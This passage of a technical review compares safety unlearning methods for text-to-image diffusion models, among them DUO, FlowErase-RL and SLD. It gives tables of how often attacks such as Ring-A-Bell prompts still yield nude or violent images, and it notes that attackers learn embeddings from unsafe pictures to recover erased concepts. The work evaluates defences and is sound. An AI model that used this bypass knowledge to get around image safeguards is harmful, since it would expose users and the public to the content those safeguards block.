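E is the model's error in predicting the noise added to a picture, and "ref" marks the original model's error. As before, a higher β keeps the model closer to the original. An extra term prevents changes to the model's first step, which starts from pure noise.

A model trained on a picture of a naked woman in a forest, labeled only as unsafe, might learn to avoid women or forests instead of nudity. Pairing the picture with a safe version that differs only in the nudity isolates the feature to avoid. Park and colleagues also left the layers that process the prompt unchanged, so that the restriction would depend less on wording. They found violence hard to unlearn as one concept, so they trained separately on blood, suffering, guns and horror and combined the results.

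Shin, Na and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, reproduced DUO at four values of β and tested it with 95 Ring-A-Bell prompts for nudity. Between 7.4 and 55.8 percent of the pictures were unsafe, depending on β, so a single figure for DUO means little unless β is also given.

Preference training of this kind may also fail on fast image models, which need only 2 to 8 steps instead of 50 or more. In an ordinary diffusion model, the error in the predicted noise is proportional to the error in the finished picture. Patel, Fang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that many fast models calculate the picture differently, so the two errors are no longer proportional. They found that DUO's type of training worked much less well on such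 models, and replaced the noise error with the difference between the pictures the model predicts at neighboring steps. A developer who switches to a faster model can't assume that the same training method will still work for a restriction.

*FlowErase-RL* (2026) describes training with a reward instead of preferences. For nudity, the reward for each picture is:

reward = neutral score − 2 × sensitive score + match with a safe version of the prompt

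A ready-made nudity detector supplies the first two scores, and CLIP supplies the third. The program makes several pictures from each prompt and trains the model toward those that score above the group's average. On some rounds, it switches to unrelated prompts and rewards ordinary quality, more often once the erasure is working well. GPT-4 wrote the nudity prompts, and no one labeled anything for the task. The detector provides the feedback that a person's marks provide in HERO.

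The researchers tested the method on a fast version of Flux, using prompts from four attacks and a collection of ordinary prompts. They report an average "attack success rate" of 8.7 percent, compared with 50.8 percent for ESD, 30.8 percent for EraseAnything and 28.0 percent for DVE. These rates measure how much exposure remains relative to the unprotected model, not the share of attempts that succeeded. On the ordinary prompts, for example, NudeNet found 602 exposed body parts in the unprotected model's pictures and 53 after training, which gives the reported rate of 8.8 percent. The rates therefore can't be compared with those for BLOCK or SafePatch.

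The result is more convincing because NudeNet was not the detector used in training. Its detections of male genitals rose from 4 to 11, while all other detections together fell from 598 to 42. The increase is based on few detections, but a training detector that missed male genitals would have this effect. Image quality held up on Flux, but on the smaller Stable Diffusion 1.4, FID (lower is better) rose from 34.9 to 56.4.

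### Whether safeguards add up

Two safeguards that each let through 20 percent of attacks when used alone will together let through 4 percent only if the second works as well on attacks that beat the first. Shin and colleagues tested this by adding SLD or SAFREE to models already trained with DUO. SLD and SAFREE both guide the picture away from a list of named concepts. The table shows the share of unsafe pictures for the nudity prompts.

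| β | DUO alone | With SLD | With SAFREE | With SLD and a learned embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 10.3% | 5.3% | 6.3% | 0.0% |
| 500 | 7.4% | 6.3% | 15.8% | 2.1% |
| 1,000 | 28.4% | 28.4% | 31.6% | 1.1% |
| 2,000 | 55.8% | 51.6% | 43.2% | 6.3% |

SLD helped little, and SAFREE made two of the four versions worse. Shin and colleagues explain that guidance away from "nudity" relies on how that word changes the model's output. After unlearning, the word barely changes the output, so the guidance has almost no direction to follow. They therefore learned an embedding for the concept from 77 unsafe pictures, as attackers do to recover erased concepts, and steered the model away from that embedding instead.

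Adding the learned embedding gave the low rates in the last column, but it also changed the pictures more. On a scale where 1 means identical to the original model's pictures, similarity at β = 2,000 fell from 0.80 to 0.71. DUO alone at β = 500 gave 7.4 percent unsafe pictures with a similarity of 0.70, so adding the embedding at β = 2,000 had little advantage over stronger unlearning. At β = 1,000, the combination gave 1.1 percent unsafe pictures, and no setting of DUO alone came near that.

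SLD does have some effect on violence, so "ineffective" is too strong a word. On 150 ordinary prompts, adding SLD to DUO at β = 1,000 cut unsafe pictures from 38.7 to 24.0 percent, with a similarity of 0.78. DUO alone matched that rate only at β = 500, where the similarity was 0.63.

DiSCO seems to show the opposite pattern, reducing attack success by 37 percent on unprotected models and by 53 percent on protected ones. Its score compares pictures and does not depend on the model's reaction to a word, so unlearning that word doesn't necessarily weaken it. The difference could also arise because DiSCO always generates a second picture, and an attack that only just gets past a safeguard may fail on a second try anyway. Zhang and colleagues compared DiSCO with random words only on an unprotected model, so their results can't separate the two explanations.

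### Where a few hundred human labels fit in

None of these studies tests an image model that learned its restriction from a few hundred human labels. DiSCO uses about that many judgments, but to guide a search for better prompts, not to train the image model. Censored sampling and HERO do use such labels to steer or train the model, but none of the comparisons include them. A dash in the table marks a test that the researchers did not report.

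| Safeguard | Human labels | Attacker's access | Attack result | Quality cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Censored sampling | About 600 for lettering | – | – | Variety judged only by eye |
| HERO | 512 | – | – | Slightly less variety on other tasks |
| DiSCO | 50 labeled pictures per system | Prompts made in advance | 67.1% → 46.2% (Stable Diffusion 1.4) | Captions matched about 5% less well |
| DUO | None | Black-box | 7.4% at the best of four settings | Similarity to original pictures 0.70 |
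| FlowErase-RL | None | Black-box and white-box methods | 8.7% of original exposure remained (Flux) | None measured on Flux, large on Stable Diffusion 1.4 |
| SafePatch | Approval of 1,000 to 10,000 pairs | Black-box | Nudity 81% → 6%, violence 96% → 24% | None measured, but more computing |
| BLOCK | None | Black-box | 58.08% → 25.21% (Stable Diffusion 3.5) | FID 21.3 → 22.8 (Flux) |
| CRG | None | Prompts made in advance | 89.5% → 2.1% (Ring-A-Bell) | Captions matched about 1% less well |
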